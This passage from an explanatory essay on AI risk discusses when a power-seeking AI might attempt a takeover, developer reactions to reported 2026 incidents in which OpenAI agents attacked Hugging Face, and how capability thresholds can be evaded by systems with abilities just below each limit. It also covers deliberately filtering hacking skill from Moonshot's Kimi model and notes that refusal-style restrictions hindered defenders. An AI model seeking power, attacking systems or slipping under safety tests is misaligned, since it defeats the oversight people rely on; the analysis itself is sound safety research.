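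This reasoning assumes that the AI has a goal beyond its current task and gets nothing from cooperating. An AI that expected to achieve 20 percent of what it wanted by cooperating with people would not give that up for a 10 percent chance of achieving everything. An AI with poor strategic judgement might also misjudge its odds. Early, failed attempts would be more common if it were overconfident and rarer if it were too cautious.

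A failed attempt to seize power could be a useful warning, and the response to the 2026 incidents suggests how developers might react. OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot". It temporarily paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, kept its largest planned training run on hold and delayed its Astra model. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic added real-time monitoring and stricter training controls. Anthropic also gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. These are substantial changes for incidents in which no agent tried to seize power. But the delay to Astra was short. By October, Moonshot was comparing its new model's scores with those of GPT-6 Astra.

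People could also draw the wrong lesson from a failure, for example by blaming a configuration error and correcting only that. The AIs that fail in public are likely to be the impatient or clumsy ones, so catching them is little evidence about whether a more patient system is waiting. A failed attempt involving a biological weapon might serve as a warning, but it could also kill millions of people.

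### Thresholds for separate abilities

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to testing new models for particular dangerous abilities. A framework sets a threshold for each ability, such as being able to give an untrained person serious help with making a biological weapon. When a model reaches a threshold, the company has to add safeguards before releasing it, and sometimes before developing it further. The safeguards may include filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security for the model's weights.

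According to Morris and colleagues, the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI focused on two kinds of peak, hacking and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Since the July incident, OpenAI has also tied some safeguards to a model's general capability. It now monitors the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For models in the Astra class, which may have critical hacking abilities, it monitors reasoning during all tool use.

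Developers have treated persuasion less consistently. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked it alongside hacking and weapons, but the April 2025 version removed it from the tracked categories. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for persuasion in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies signing it must assess.

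It is hard to decide where to set a threshold for persuasion. AI already outperforms expert debaters in short typed conversations, but the effects are modest and mostly fade. Influence built on years of good advice is more worrying, but it would take years to test.

Separate thresholds can also miss abilities that are dangerous only together. Suppose a framework sets a threshold of 5 for each of hacking, persuasion and planning, and a route to power requires scores of 4, 4 and 3. A system that scores 4 on all three can follow the route without reaching any threshold. A system that scores 6 on hacking and 0 on the others exceeds the hacking threshold but cannot follow the route.

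A framework can catch every system able to follow a known route if, for each route, it sets the threshold for at least one required ability no higher than the level the route requires. Let *T*ᵢ be the threshold for ability *i* and, as before, let *a*ᵢ be the system's level and *t*ᵢₖ the level that route *k* requires. If *T*ᵢ ≤ *t*ᵢₖ for some ability that the route needs, any system able to follow the route has *a*ᵢ ≥ *t*ᵢₖ ≥ *T*ᵢ and so reaches that threshold. In the example, lowering the hacking threshold from 5 to 4 would be enough, but it would also impose safeguards on many programming assistants that could not follow the route. The framework could also still miss systems that follow unknown routes, since nobody has a complete list.

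Thresholds for single abilities therefore work best for systems with a few very strong abilities. A system with uniform abilities just below every threshold would pass every test. Developers could reduce this problem by also testing whole operations, such as a simulated attack that requires a model to plan, break into a network and deceive an employee.

### Keeping dangerous abilities low

Developers could also make a system uneven on purpose, by keeping dangerous abilities low and useful ones high. A model that knows little about hacking or weapons has fewer ways to do harm, but a lack of common sense might leave it less restrained. The safest profile would combine good judgement with deliberate gaps in dangerous skills.

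Moonshot tried to create such a gap before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and the developer then has little power to monitor its use or update its safeguards (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Moonshot did not want an open model to push the limits of what AI can do in hacking. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company traced the model's growing skill to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

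The released model solved 81.0 percent of the hacking tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5 percent for the version without the removals. The removals therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But they took away only about a sixth of the 57.2 points that the unfiltered version had gained over K3, so K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

Filtering may work better for knowledge than for skill. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed text about biological threats from the training data and then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models did not become measurably worse at unrelated tasks, and they resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Moonshot had a harder job because it started from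 K3, which could already solve a third of the hacking tasks, and because programming and hacking require many of the same skills. For instance, finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

Deliberate gaps face several objections:

- **Conversion.** A model that is good at programming or AI research might acquire the missing ability or help somebody build a model that has it. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced AI might remove its own weaknesses by directing its own learning. A gap in hacking therefore offers less protection if skill at AI research remains high.
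- **Later training.** Anyone with a model's weights can train it on the material that the developer removed. The models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood a considerable amount of this, but 300 million tokens is not much for a government or a large company.
- **Combination.** The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when it was in front of them, for example through a search tool. A filtered model with good planning could also work with an unfiltered model that is good at hacking, in a small version of patchwork AGI.

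Limiting an ability in one company's model also does little if other companies don't limit it in theirs. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent of the hacking tasks, more than the filtered K3.1 Pro, so an attacker could use that instead. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute found open models generally four to seven months behind closed ones in performance, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

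Limits on dangerous abilities can also hinder defence. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff first tried using a model from a leading American developer. Fortune (2026) reports that the model's restrictions on hacking hindered their work, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Those restrictions were safeguards on how people could use the model. A gap in its training would have been worse for the defenders, because the developer could not have removed it for them.
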